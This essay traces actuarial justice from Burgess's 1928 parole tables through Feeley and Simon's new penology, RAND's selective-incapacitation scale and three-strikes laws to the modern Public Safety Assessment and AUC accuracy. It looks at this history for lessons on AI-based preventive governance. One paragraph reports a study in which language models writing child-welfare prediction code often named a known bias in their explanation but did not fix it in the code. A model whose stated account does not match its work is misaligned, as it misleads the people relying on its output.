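# What the rise of actuarial justice predicts about AI-enabled preventive governance

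## From judging acts to managing groups by risk

Actuarial justice is criminal justice that sorts people by statistical risk and manages the resulting groups. A car insurer sets premiums using estimates of how many drivers of each kind will crash next year, though it cannot tell which ones will. Officials who practise actuarial justice likewise decide which offenders to hold or release by looking at how often people with similar histories have offended before.

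Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon (1992) argued in *The new penology* that American prisons, courts and parole offices were turning away from the individual offender and towards managing risky groups. Two years later they named this practice actuarial justice. Feeley told Zysman and Sicardi (2019), in *¿Una justicia actuarial?*, that he had wanted a more descriptive title and that the two terms are synonyms.

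Governments that hope to use AI to act before harm occurs would be building on this practice, which has about a century of records.

### One burglar, two questions

A court or parole board can ask what a man did and what he deserves for it, and it can also ask which risk group he belongs to. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, reprints an Illinois parole board's note on a young man who had pleaded guilty to burglary and larceny and entered prison in 1926. He had already served a term on a state farm and had been acquitted of killing his stepfather. The authorities thought him "a pretty bad young man". The board had released his partner, who had no record, but kept the young man in prison because it thought he needed "a substantial lesson".

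Much about this is unjust (an acquittal shouldn't count against anybody), but the board at least judged him as an individual. It weighed what he had done, what sort of person he seemed to be and what he deserved.

In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a way to estimate a prisoner's risk of breaking parole without forming an opinion of him. A clerk would look up twenty-one factors, including the man's offence, the number of people he committed it with, his father's nationality, his work record and the size of his home town. The man would get a point for each factor on which men in his category broke parole less often than average. A burglar with three points would join the group with two to four points, 76% of whom had broken parole. With seventeen points, he would join a group in which 1.5% had.

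The burglar can dispute the board's note by saying that the court acquitted him, or that his partner did the same burglary and went home. His only answer to the 76% figure is that he belongs to the other 24%, and everyone else in his group can say the same. Burgess recognized this, writing that the prediction "would not be absolute in any given case" but would hold on average for a considerable number of cases.

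### From parole tables to bail forms

The reformers who created parole boards wanted punishment to fit the individual, which seems the opposite of deciding parole by a statistical table. At a conference in Chicago in 1909, leading American legal scholars called for punishment fitted to "that man, and for the cause of that man's crime". Judges began to hand down indeterminate sentences, which set a wide range of years and let a parole board choose when to release the prisoner within it. But the boards had too few staff to judge each prisoner individually. In the mid-1920s, Illinois had a supervisor and three assistants to decide parole for more than seven thousand prisoners, and the prisoners they did see got two or three minutes each.

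Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, describe how escaping prisoners armed with scissors murdered a deputy warden in 1926, and how police then found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. After the scandal, the governor appointed a commission of experts that included Burgess. Burgess was not a strong statistician, and he sat in on a colleague's course to brush up.

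Burgess and his colleagues studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three state prisons. They classified each man by "social type", such as hobo, ne'er-do-well, gangster or farm boy, but the same type could have very different violation rates at different prisons. Of the hobos from the reformatory at Pontiac, 14.3% broke parole, compared with 70.5% of those from Joliet. For drug addicts the figures were 4.3% and 83.3%. Small numbers probably explain much of the difference. Burgess also tested his points system on the same 3,000 men whose records he had used to build it, which makes any forecast look more accurate, so the spread from 1.5% to 76% is a best case.

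The parole board adopted the system anyway in 1932 and 1933. Burgess had told its members that violation rates should be as useful to them as similar rates were to insurers, and the legislature paid for sociologists and actuaries to make a prediction for every man up for parole. One of them, Ferris Laune, held the title "Sociologist and Actuary" at Joliet.

What the score measured is disputed. Officially, a parole board wanted to know whether a prisoner had reformed. Stevenson and Cox note that nearly all the facts Burgess used were fixed by the time of sentencing, and that the only real measure of conduct in prison was the prisoner's punishment record. A man could spend five years changing his life and hardly change his score. They conclude that the tool ranked people by a lasting propensity to crime, an idea they trace to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has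 children. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, but the link between his membership and his table is indirect, as they acknowledge about early risk assessment in general. Their point about the missing measures of reform does not depend on that link.

Treatment remained the official aim for another forty years. By 1970 every state and the federal government had indeterminate sentencing, under which prisoners were, in theory, released once they were rehabilitated. Statistical prediction was still rare in 1961, when only one state besides Illinois used it for parole. Harcourt thinks that officials had wanted prediction all along but lacked the money for it. That fits the chaos of the Illinois files in the 1920s, but it fits the following decades less well, since a points table costs much less than a psychiatrist.

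The next push came from liberals who wanted to get people out of jail. In *Reflexiones sobre los orígenes de la justicia actuarial*, Feeley recalls how Herbert Sturz, a young social worker and magazine writer, took up the cause of New Yorkers jailed on minor charges because they could not raise $500 bail, or even a bondsman's 10% fee. Some stayed in jail far longer than any likely sentence. Sturz reasoned that people with strong ties to the community would turn up for trial without money at stake. In 1961 his organisation, which became the Vera Institute, started sending law students to interview people soon after their first court appearance. The students asked about such things as a lease, a phone bill in the person's own name and a steady job, and recommended that people with these ties be released on a promise to return.

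The law professor Caleb Foote wanted a different reform, in which the courts would give the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive bail a definite meaning. Such a right would have covered everyone, whereas a forecast helps only the people who score well. But Sturz had the support of the mayor, the Ford Foundation and the press, and Foote's proposal received little attention.

The President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice, which reported in 1967, admired Sturz. Most of its task forces wanted more social welfare and a stronger adversarial trial. Feeley singles out the task force on science and technology, which used systems analysis, the study of an organisation as a flow of inputs and outputs, to treat police, courts and prisons as parts of a single system. The only dissenter he can remember within the commission's work is George Kelling, later famous for the "broken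 windows" theory of policing. Kelling objected that criminal procedure was deliberately designed as an obstacle course, because obstacles divide power and protect rights. Engineers who remove the obstacles to make the system more efficient also remove that protection.

People lost faith in treatment soon afterwards. In 1974 Robert Martinson asked what worked in rehabilitating offenders, and the answer that spread was "nothing". Liberals joined conservatives in replacing flexible sentences with fixed ones, which turned out to be much longer. Maine abolished parole in 1975, and Illinois, where parole prediction began, followed a few years later.

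Harcourt doubts that fixed sentences were much of a return to judging acts, because the new guidelines relied heavily on criminal history, which parole statisticians were settling on as their best predictor. The federal Salient Factor Score, a parole tool of the 1970s, had seven items, compared with Burgess's twenty-one, and most of the seven concerned past offending. It dropped Burgess's categories such as "hobo" and "farm boy", and with them most of the interest in how a person came to crime. Harcourt's argument is a little too neat, since a judge who cares only about desert may also think a fifth burglary worse than a first. Still, risk assessment tools did spread in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*.

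Bail is the clearest example of this change of purpose. In 1984 Congress allowed all federal courts to detain defendants before trial if they were considered dangerous. Agencies that had predicted who would miss a court date began predicting who would commit a crime. Feeley writes that their staff welcomed the new job as a sign of confidence in their methods.

### What Feeley and Simon thought had changed

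Feeley and Simon tried out their account around 1990 at a conference on keeping prison numbers down. The audience included guards from California's state prisons and the head of the corrections department. Simon appealed to them as people who had signed up to change lives, not to rearrange baggage at an airport. Feeley says the audience was quite bewildered.

*The new penology* (Slingeneyer, 2007) divides Feeley and Simon's account into three parts. One concerns language. Officials used to speak of guilt or, in the treatment years, of diagnosis. Feeley and Simon found them speaking of probabilities and of how offending is distributed across a population. In this vocabulary, crime is a normal risk, like illness or unemployment, that a society expects at some rate and tries to keep tolerable. An offender is described as a member of a subgroup with a known rate of offending.

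The aims changed as well. When a prison sets out to reform people, outsiders can see if it fails. By the 1980s, on this account, managers were judging their agencies by what they could control, such as whether staff followed procedure and whether scarce cells went to the riskiest prisoners. Feeley and Simon wrote that the criminology serving such managers is "not a criminology at all, but an applied branch of systems theory".

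Officials drew up profiles to sort people at every stage, from the police stop to the parole hearing. They graded custody by risk, with prison for the highest-risk group and closer or looser supervision for the rest. Some researchers wanted to go further and give the longest terms to those they predicted would offend most, a policy called selective incapacitation. Simon's research on parole describes a scheme for grading supervision, which divided released prisoners into "control", "service" and "minimum supervision" files and fixed the officer's work in advance for each. Drug testing fitted the same pattern, since parole officers who in the treatment era had to judge whether a man was overcoming his habit now needed to know whether he had tested positive.

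Feeley and Simon observed that agencies counted results differently as the purpose of parole changed. When parole existed to help people resettle, a parolee's return to prison was a failure for both him and the agency. Once the purpose was control, the same return was evidence that supervision was working. The word "recidivism" began to give way to "rate of return", and a high rate could pass for good work. Simon found that an agency could even measure parole's success by how many weeks it had delayed the return. This is a serious defect in a measure, because the agency can credit supervision with keeping parolees in line if few go back and with catching them if many do. It therefore cannot learn from its results that it is doing harm or wasting money.

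Feeley and Simon also said that Burgess's statistics described people, whereas later statistics "generate the subject itself". Burgess counted how men such as hobos and farm boys fared on parole, and anyone in Chicago in 1928 could have recognized such men without statistics. A "high-rate offender" is a person in the upper part of a distribution, so the category does not exist until somebody has run the numbers. Sheldon Messinger, a Berkeley colleague who discussed the ideas with them, had worried about the same thing in research on criminal careers, where researchers built a composite that matched no actual person and then reasoned about offenders as if it did.

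Harcourt (2009), in *Neoliberal Penality*, warns against putting too much weight on the 1970s as a turning point, since Illinois had working actuarial tools by the early 1930s. Burgess's own report supports him and shows more continuity than Feeley and Simon's contrast allows. Burgess suggested that parole officers spend less time on men who would succeed without attention and more on the doubtful ones, which amounts to allocating resources by risk. Actuarial techniques were also less widely used in practice than the theory implies. Feeley concedes, citing a 2003 survey, that few pretrial agencies had a valid risk instrument and that most relied on intuition. The best-supported part of the account is therefore the change in aims. Officials in 1930 had actuarial tables and at least professed to want reform. By the 1980s many no longer did, although critics pointed out that politicians and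 voters still talked about wickedness.

### Fender-benders and Foucault

Feeley came to the idea through the law of car accidents. In the autumn of 1972, he took Guido Calabresi's class on accident law at Yale, and after class he walked to the lower criminal court in New Haven to watch petty cases. Calabresi had recently argued in *The Costs of Accidents* that the law does little to deter accidents and that finding out who was at fault can cost more than the damage. In his view, a sensible system would ignore fault and manage accidents as cheaply as possible, as insurers already did without judging anyone's morals.

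Feeley began to see the court's cases as similar to a series of minor car accidents. Nobody there seemed to believe that fines deterred anyone, and the officials mostly wanted to move cases along in a roughly fair way. The fines were also small compared with the insurance costs of an accident. A typical fine was $50 or $100, while an accident could raise a driver's premium by two or three times that amount every year for three to five years. Compared with a $100 fine, the accident could add $600 to $1,500 in premiums.

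The comparison with insurance explains a lot about how officials came to think, but it fails on the important point of who is protected. A bad driver gets cover in return for paying a higher premium, while a prisoner with a bad score is held for more years to protect other people.

Simon came to the subject through the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He and Messinger admired *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault's history of how institutions train and correct the individual body, but much of what they saw in American criminal justice did not seem to train anybody. Simon asked Foucault about this when he visited Berkeley in 1983. By then Foucault thought that worry about dangerous individuals had given way to worry about risk, and that social insurance had contributed greatly to the change. His student François Ewald wrote a book on insurance as a way of governing, and the sociologist Robert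 Castel made a related argument about psychiatry. Castel's *From dangerousness to risk* points out that calling a patient dangerous means claiming he has a certain quality while admitting that it is only a probability, since the proof can come only after he has done something. Speaking of risk avoids this problem because a risk factor is not presented as a fact about his character.

### Acting before there is an offence

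Nearly everyone discussed so far had been convicted of a crime, and the rest had been charged with one. Preventive governance means state action against a person, place or activity because of a predicted harm, and its targets need not have broken any law. The prediction can come from a statistical score, a profile or a doctor's opinion.

In parole, the conviction gives the state authority over the prisoner, and the maximum sentence limits how long that authority lasts. Burgess's burglar would be released when his maximum sentence expired, however badly he scored. Without a conviction, the forecast has to justify the state's action, and unless lawmakers set some other limit, it also determines how long the action lasts.

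Some of these measures are brief. American officials drew up profiles of likely aircraft hijackers in the 1960s, and of drug couriers and people-smugglers in the 1970s, to pick out travellers for investigation. Others last much longer, such as *rétention de sûreté*, a form of preventive detention that France adopted in February 2008. Harcourt mentions it as a case where officials adopted the logic of actuarial prediction without necessarily using the instruments. Among the developments of the same period, he lists video surveillance, DNA databases and data mining, which also cover people nobody has singled out.

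Some early proponents of prediction wanted to use it on people who had not been convicted of any crime. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, who built prediction tables at Harvard in the same years as Burgess, wanted the state to find future delinquents in childhood. They also wanted tribunals outside the ordinary criminal process that could lock up the incorrigible for life. In 1939 Minnesota passed a law allowing the state to confine a potential sex offender indefinitely before he had committed any crime. The statute covered people with a "psychopathic personality", one sign of which was a "lack of customary standards of good judgment" that made a person irresponsible in sexual matters and so dangerous to others. George Vold, a criminologist who had written his dissertation on predicting success on parole, chaired the expert committee that had called for such a power.

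## What the theory forecast in the 1990s and what happened

Feeley told Zysman and Sicardi that he and Simon were trying to capture the outline of a change that was already happening. They never published dated predictions, but their account had fairly clear implications for the future, and anyone using it to forecast what states will do with AI should know how those turned out.

The gloomiest implication came from Feeley and Simon's writing on the "underclass", people whom officials had come to see as permanently poor and beyond the help of any programme. As Slingeneyer explains, an agency with this view has little reason to spend money on reintegrating offenders. It will exclude and watch them as cheaply as it can, and will have to keep doing so because it doesn't expect them to change. This implied that prisons and supervision would grow, and that officials would lose interest in the individuals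 they dealt with. Feeley and Simon thought the courts might slow the process.

Their favourite piece of evidence was a plan for selective incapacitation that the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, published in 1982. They read it as a sign of where sentencing was heading.

### Seven points for a robber

Selective incapacitation first appealed to people who wanted fewer prisoners. David Greenberg (1975), in *The Incapacitative Effect of Imprisonment*, reported that several prison administrators thought at most 10 to 15% of inmates threatened anyone's safety, which implied that the rest could be released.

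In the same year the political scientist James Q. Wilson popularised a much blunter policy, collective incapacitation. Courts would give everyone convicted of certain felonies the same prison term, without trying to work out who was dangerous. Wilson thought this could cut robbery by 20% or more. His estimate depended on how many crimes a typical offender commits in a year (λ, or lambda). Locking people up prevents a lot of crime if λ is high but little if it is low. A National Academy of Sciences panel pointed out in 1978 that nobody had good evidence on λ, and researchers lost much of their enthusiasm for the policy.

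Peter Greenwood and his colleagues at RAND tried to get the evidence by asking prisoners. *Selective Incapacitation* (Greenwood and Abrahamse, 1982) drew on a 1977 survey of 2,100 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas. Half of the men who admitted to robberies said they had committed fewer than five a year, but a tenth said more than 87. Among burglars, half reported fewer than six a year and a tenth more than 230. If a few offenders commit most of the crime, a state could prevent much of it with a small number of cells, provided it can identify them.

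Greenwood used a seven-point scale to identify high-rate offenders. A man got one point each for having spent more than half of the previous two years locked up, having an earlier conviction for the same crime, having been convicted before he was 16, and having been in a state or federal juvenile institution. He got another point for using heroin or barbiturates in the past two years, another for using them as a juvenile, and another for having had a job for less than half of the past two years. Men in each score band reported the following average number of crimes per year.

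| Crime and state | Low (0–1 points) | Medium (2–3 points) | High (4 or more points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery, California | 2.2 | 11.0 | 30.9 |
| Robbery, Michigan | 6.1 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
| Robbery, Texas | 1.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Burglary, California | 12.6 | 87.6 | 156.3 |
| Burglary, Michigan | 71.6 | 34.0 | 101.4 |
| Burglary, Texas | 6.0 | 20.5 | 51.1 |

The results are impressive for the California robbers but less so for the Michigan burglars. The Michigan men classed as "low-rate" reported twice as many burglaries as those classed as "medium-rate", although the low-rate group had only 25 men, so a few prolific burglars could explain the difference.

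To turn these rates into a sentencing policy, Greenwood used a formula for the share of his potential crimes that an offender still commits when the state sometimes imprisons him:

1 / (1 + λqJS)

Here q is the chance of arrest and conviction for any one crime, J is the chance that a conviction leads to a prison or jail term, and S is the average term in years. A man who would commit ten crimes a year if free might face a 3% chance of conviction for each, a 50% chance of prison after conviction and a two-year term. The formula then gives 1/1.3, or 77%, so imprisonment prevents 23% of his crimes.

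Imprisoning someone from California's high-scoring group for a year prevents about 31 robberies, compared with about two for someone from the low-scoring group. Greenwood therefore proposed longer terms for high scorers and shorter terms for everyone else. He estimated that California could cut robbery by 15% while holding 5% fewer robbers. To get the same reduction by lengthening every robber's term equally, the state would need 25% more prisoners. The proposal appealed to states with overcrowded prisons and voters who were afraid of crime.

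The estimates were much less favorable for other groups. Cutting burglary in California by 15% would require 7% more prisoners, and cutting robbery in Texas by 10% would require 30% more. Most of the publicity was about the estimate for California robbers.

### How the promise shrank

Andrew von Hirsch and Don Gottfredson reworked Greenwood's numbers in their own *Selective Incapacitation* (1983–84). Gottfredson had devised a parole score for California's prison department, so he was not opposed to prediction itself. They first objected that Greenwood had not predicted anything. A prediction study records facts about people at one date and later checks what they have done since. Greenwood had taken both the seven facts and the crimes from a single questionnaire about the past. He also hadn't tested the scale on a second group of prisoners, a mistake Burgess had also made in 1928.

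Even among the prisoners used to build the scale, 56% of those with four or more points, the score that marked men out for long sentences, had reported low or medium crime rates. Among the men with fewer points, 16% were high-rate offenders. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson concluded that the scale was about as accurate as older parole tables.

Greenwood and Abrahamse answered complaints about false positives by arguing that judges and parole boards already guess who is dangerous, and make more of these errors than the scale does. This is the right comparison, and critics of risk scores often skip it. But Greenwood and Abrahamse tested the scale on the same men whose data they had used to build it, which biased the comparison in its favour.

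Getting reliable information for sentencing was probably a more damaging problem. Prisoners had told the RAND interviewers about their drug use and work history when nothing seemed to depend on the answers. A court would have to rely on official records or ask a robber whether he used heroin at fifteen, and he would have a reason to lie because a "yes" could add years to his sentence. Jan and Marcia Chaiken, who worked on the same survey, reported in 1983 that five of the seven factors were either missing from official records or had no predictive value when researchers took them from those records.

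The estimate of crime prevented had a separate problem because Greenwood could survey only robbers who had been caught. By his figures, 2.58% of robberies in California led to prison or jail. At that rate, a man who commits 31 robberies in a year has a better than even chance of being locked up for one of them, while a man who commits two has a chance of about 5%. Imprisoned robbers are therefore unusually active, and their average crime rate is a poor guide to that of robbers still on the street. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson compared this to studying a town's drug users by interviewing patients in its treatment centres.

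Greenwood acknowledged several of these limits. He called for other researchers to repeat the work with data collected over time, and he wondered whether gangs would recruit replacements for imprisoned robbers. *Predicting the Career Criminal*, a later test of the scale, noted that no large replication had yet supported it. Re-analyses by Christy Visher in 1986 and Kathleen Auerhahn in 1999 also made the scale look less promising. Greenwood and Susan Turner subtitled their 1987 follow-up, *Selective incapacitation revisited*, "why the high-rate offenders are hard to predict".

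Researchers had been questioning Feeley and Simon's favourite example for most of a decade when *The new penology* came out in 1992.

### Three strikes instead

Legislators soon acted differently from what the theory forecast. In 1993 Washington State approved a law requiring life imprisonment without parole after a third conviction for a serious felony, and thirteen more states passed "three strikes" laws in 1994. In a *Los Angeles Times* poll that year, only 17% of respondents opposed such a law.

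Simon's *The Rhetoric of Vengeance* (1996) describes how this happened in California. After a former prisoner kidnapped a girl, Polly Klaas, from a slumber party at her home and murdered her, the legislature passed an especially severe law, with life sentences for third-time offenders and long terms for other repeat felons, whether or not they were violent. Voters then approved the law too, in a ballot initiative, although nobody disputed the forecast that it would double state prison spending.

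Three strikes singles out repeat offenders, so it can be read as selective incapacitation with very few criteria, but it would often pick different people than Greenwood's scale would. Suppose a man of 45 commits a robbery after two robbery convictions in his twenties. He has a steady job, takes no drugs and had no trouble with the law as a boy. He gets one point on the scale, so Greenwood would class him as a low-rate offender and give him a shorter term. Under three strikes he could get life. A heroin user of 20 who has no job, a conviction at 15, time in a state juvenile institution and a drug habit going back to his teens gets five points. Greenwood would hold him for longer, but he might not have a single strike.

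Feeley and Simon have disagreed on how to classify these laws. About a decade after their articles, Feeley listed three strikes among the more modest variations of selective incapacitation. In the 2018 interview with Zysman and Sicardi, Simon called three strikes a completely non-actuarial system that let prosecutors decide who was dangerous without any evidence. He said one of the biggest mistakes he and Feeley had made was to treat RAND's work as a clear sign of what was coming. Simon's later view seems right, because if counting convictions were enough to make a law actuarial, almost any severe law about repeat offenders would confirm the theory.

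Simon also said that much of the talk about just punishment in those years was cover for a commitment to general incapacitation. This resembles the collective policy that Wilson had championed and researchers had largely abandoned. Such a policy needs no scale to predict each offender's risk, and it is easy for politicians to explain.

Experts had little influence in this period, whatever their methods. Federal law set the same five-year minimum sentence for possessing 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder, and the people prosecuted over crack were overwhelmingly Black. When the US Sentencing Commission recommended narrowing the gap, Congress and the Clinton administration rejected the advice. Feeley recalls that President Clinton chose Alfred Blumstein to head the National Institute of Justice, the federal agency that funds research on crime. Blumstein had led the systems-analysis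 work for the 1967 crime commission and was a nearly pure example of the new manager. Senators thought he was too left-wing, and his name was withdrawn.

### Officials who speak two languages

Critics had noticed that parts of the theory did not fit. In *Penal Modernism and Postmodernism*, David Garland (1995) challenged the broader claim that punishment had become "postmodern", which Simon had made most forcefully. He thought Simon was good on what had gone wrong with the older ideals but "disappointingly thin" on what was new. When Simon was later asked which subsequent works by colleagues had most influenced his and Feeley's thinking, he joked that the two of them had actually written a book themselves, Garland's *The Culture of Control*, which describes a system obsessed with risk.

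Pat O'Malley's criticism is more useful for forecasting. Governments can use risk for very different purposes, and statistical sorting of offenders is only one of them. O'Malley described a "new prudentialism", in which the state expects individuals to manage their own risks. Cauchie and Chantraine, in *Use of Risk in the Government of Crime*, discuss this alongside the new penology. Making a car park safer and reducing the harm that drugs do to their users are both ways to manage risk, but neither requires scoring prisoners. Cauchie and Chantraine also dispute the idea that managing risk removes moral judgment from punishment. A government that tells people to take responsibility for risk can blame a victim for carelessness or an offender for a bad calculation. An official can say that a man who ignored the threat of prison both deserves a long sentence and is a bad risk.

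Other critics looked at what staff did. Mona Lynch spent time with parole agents in California and reported in 1998 that they ignored much of what management wanted. Managers wanted caseloads sorted by risk, but the agents saw themselves as police officers of a sort and relied on their knowledge of each man. Kelly Hannah-Moffat, a criminologist in Toronto, argued that treatment had also survived, because it had become part of risk tools. With such a tool, a drug problem raises a prisoner's score and also marks him for a drug programme. An official can then use the same form to offer help and tighten control, which is hard to reconcile with a system that has given up on changing people.

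Feeley replies that officials are bilingual, switching between the language of guilt and need and the language of risk without noticing. He compares this to American employment law, where two kinds of proof have coexisted for years. A worker can prove discrimination by showing what the employer intended, or by showing that chance could not explain who got the jobs.

This is a believable description of how people in large organisations talk, but a weak defence of the theory. If an officer who talks about risk confirms the theory, and an officer who talks about wickedness is merely using his other language, no interview with an officer could count against it. To forecast anything, the theory's proponents have to specify which language will determine the decision in a given case.

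Feeley's better reply separates a strong version of actuarial justice from a weak one. The strong version requires predictions that work, which few pretrial agencies had. In the weak version, the ambition to predict is enough to create an organisation with staff, authority and new duties. By 2003, 337 American jurisdictions had pretrial programmes, and two-fifths of these programmes could release people without waiting for a judge. Courts knew the agencies could check compliance, so they began to make release conditional on keeping a job, attending school, paying child support or passing drug tests. Feeley writes that drug testing has now overwhelmed the bail reform of the 1960s.

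All of this happened without an accurate instrument, which is strong evidence for the weak version. Evidence of bad predictions is therefore unlikely to be enough to shut such an agency down.

The rise of vengeful politics was harder to reconcile with the theory, and Feeley and Simon disagree about it. In 1995 Anthony Bottoms named the trend "populist punitiveness", meaning politicians' use of the public's anger about crime. Feeley sees it, together with the victims' rights movement, as a return to primitive revenge that did not fit with risk management. Simon argued in *The Rhetoric of Vengeance* that it made risk management indispensable, because voters demand long sentences, the prisons fill up, and managers then need a way to sort prisoners and ration space. This is plausible, and Greenwood did use prison crowding as a selling point. But it reverses the original account by making statistical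 management a response to prisons that public anger had already filled.

### What held, what failed and what came late

The prison population grew, as the theory forecast. According to *Incapacitation*, an encyclopedia entry, the United States averaged a steady 107 prisoners per 100,000 residents until 1975. The prison population then quadrupled by the new millennium. Auerhahn examines California's sentencing reforms from this period in *Selective Incapacitation and Public Policy*. Feeley and Simon deserve only modest credit for the forecast, because the prison population had already been rising for well over a decade when they wrote. Feeley himself attributes most of the growth to people who wanted wrongdoers punished, and says that Greenwood had been talking about reducing the number of prisoners.

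The record mostly contradicts Feeley and Simon's forecast that criminal justice would lose interest in individuals. Three-strikes laws do ignore nearly everything about the individual defendant, but they don't treat him as a member of a risk group instead. Even when officials have risk scores, they may give more weight to a prisoner's own account. Simon told Zysman and Sicardi that California rates every prisoner's risk of reoffending with an elaborate actuarial system. Yet when the state considers releasing people with life sentences, it relies more on whether they show remorse and can explain why they committed the crime.

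The courts did little to slow the spread of actuarial justice. In a case about a profile of drug couriers, the defence argued that suspicion must rest on an account of the particular traveller, and that a profile only sorts people. The Supreme Court avoided the question by asking whether the facts amounted to reasonable suspicion, regardless of how the police had selected them. It also upheld pretrial detention on grounds of dangerousness, though Simon points out that it was approving a judge's personal assessment, which is hardly actuarial. The California Supreme Court did soften the state's three-strikes law in 1996, by ruling that judges could still reduce sentences under it, but that law did not use statistics.

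Statistical scoring arrived late. Feeley says actuarial justice lay relatively dormant for twenty to twenty-five years before returning under a nicer name, "algorithms". He told his interviewers that algorithms are simply the new penology again and will have all the same problems. He was surprised by who supported them. The MacArthur Foundation backed them from the left and the Arnold Foundation from the right, and California's attorney general declined to defend money bail in court partly because he expected algorithms to solve the problem. Feeley thinks the technocrats' return is connected to the victims' movement's loss of influence. The timing is consistent with his side of the argument with Simon, although low crime and the cost of full prisons could explain the return just as well.

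Feeley doubts the new tools because of what he saw happen with older ones in New York. Bail agencies there adopted more sophisticated models that needed more facts about each defendant. People under arrest often can't supply all the facts, so more files were incomplete, and the agencies marked more of them "no recommendation". Judges read that as advice against release, and more people stayed in jail.

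He had earlier chosen Virginia as the place to see the future, because the state had made selective incapacitation a guiding principle of sentencing and was building risk models for bail as well. In 2018 he reported that Virginia's pretrial detention rate was about 10% higher than in many other parts of the country, although its reformers would have expected a lower one. He admitted that he didn't know the earlier rate and that judges may have ignored the scores. He guessed that electronic monitoring would come next, with risk scores used to decide who goes free, who wears a tag and who stays in prison.

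## How a risk score is built and how accurate it gets

A risk instrument is a checklist or statistical model that turns facts about a person into a score. The ones American courts use today resemble Burgess's, which gave Illinois prisoners a point for each factor in their favour. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest to examine because its point values are public. Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp finished it in 2013 for the Arnold Foundation. Stanford Law School (2019) listed four states that used it statewide, along with the counties that include Chicago, Houston and Phoenix.

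### From a court file to a number

The developers first have to choose what to predict. A judge setting bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, but courts only have records of crimes that came to light. The PSA therefore predicts arrests, along with missed court dates. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) defines arrest to include even an arrest by summons. The data thus miss crimes by defendants who are never caught, and wrongly count innocent people who are arrested as failures.

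RisCanvi, the instrument Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009, predicts whether a released prisoner will return to prison within five years to serve a new sentence. A new sentence is better evidence of guilt than an arrest, but the data are laborious to collect. Singh and Castillo (2026) explain in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that the courts can be so slow that people finish one sentence and then return for a crime they committed before it began. Officials have to exclude these cases and don't do it regularly, so RisCanvi often lacks recent data.

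The next step is to gather past cases. VanNostrand and Lowenkamp had 1.5 million, from nearly 300 jurisdictions, and used about half. They dropped incomplete files and defendants who had stayed in jail until trial, since someone in jail can't miss court or commit a burglary. As a result, the arrest rate for high scorers describes only those whom a judge was willing to release. If judges noticed warning signs that weren't in the file and jailed those people, the high scorers they released were safer than their scores suggest.

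A similar mistake can do more harm in child protection. If social workers' visits prevent abuse in certain families, a model that learns from the recorded outcomes will rate such families as low-risk, and the agency may stop visiting them. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether large language models avoid this mistake when someone asks them to write a prediction program. Without a hint, the newest models tested avoided it in 23% of child-welfare programs and 2% of healthcare programs. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the model mentioned the problem in its explanation but did not fix it in the code. When given a fairly simple description of how past decisions had affected outcomes, the newest models avoided the mistake nearly every time, but the person asking has to know about the problem to provide that description.

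The developers then choose and weight the factors. VanNostrand and Lowenkamp tested hundreds and kept nine, none of which requires an interview. The questions about homes and jobs that Vera's law students asked in 1961 added nothing to the predictions once criminal history was in the model. Each factor's points come from its odds ratio, which is the odds of arrest for people with that factor divided by the odds for otherwise similar people without it. The developers rounded these ratios to make the form easier to fill in.

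Suppose the police arrest a man of 22 for burglary while he is awaiting trial on another charge. He has one misdemeanor conviction, has never served a sentence and missed a court date last year. On the PSA's scale for new arrests, he gets these points:

| Factor | Points available | This man |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
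| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Missed court in the past two years | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** |

Seven points convert to a score of 5 out of 6. The arrest rates in the developers' data, from lowest score to highest, were 10%, 15%, 23%, 30%, 48% and 55%, so this man belongs to a group in which 48% were arrested. Had he been 23, he would have had five points, a score of 4 and a group rate of 30%, though turning 23 can hardly change his own chances that much. The rates also come from the cases the developers used to build the scale, as Burgess's did, but this matters much less with 750,000 cases and so few factors.

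Finally, someone has to decide which scores count as high. Kentucky requires risk levels such as low, moderate and high, so Lowenkamp designed a version with them. Elsewhere, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, local officials draw up a table that matches scores to conditions of release. Statistics can't settle where "high" should begin. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on risk tools and judges, that depends on how many people a court is willing to hold unnecessarily to prevent one crime.

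### What an AUC of 0.7 means

Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Suppose two people who were later arrested had scored 5 and 3, and two who were not had scored 4 and 1. Of the four possible pairs of one person who was arrested and one who was not, the arrested person has the higher score in three, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

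Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results of several earlier reviews. For six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people found 0.57 to 0.75. If you pair a person who had the predicted outcome with one who didn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks the wrong person higher about three times in ten. This is clearly better than guessing and probably useful for deciding whom a parole officer should visit first, but it is a weak basis for predicting what any particular person will do.

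A good AUC also doesn't guarantee that the percentages are right. A tool whose estimates were double everyone's true risk would rank people just as well as one whose estimates were correct. Very few validation studies report calibration, which compares the predicted rates with what happened.

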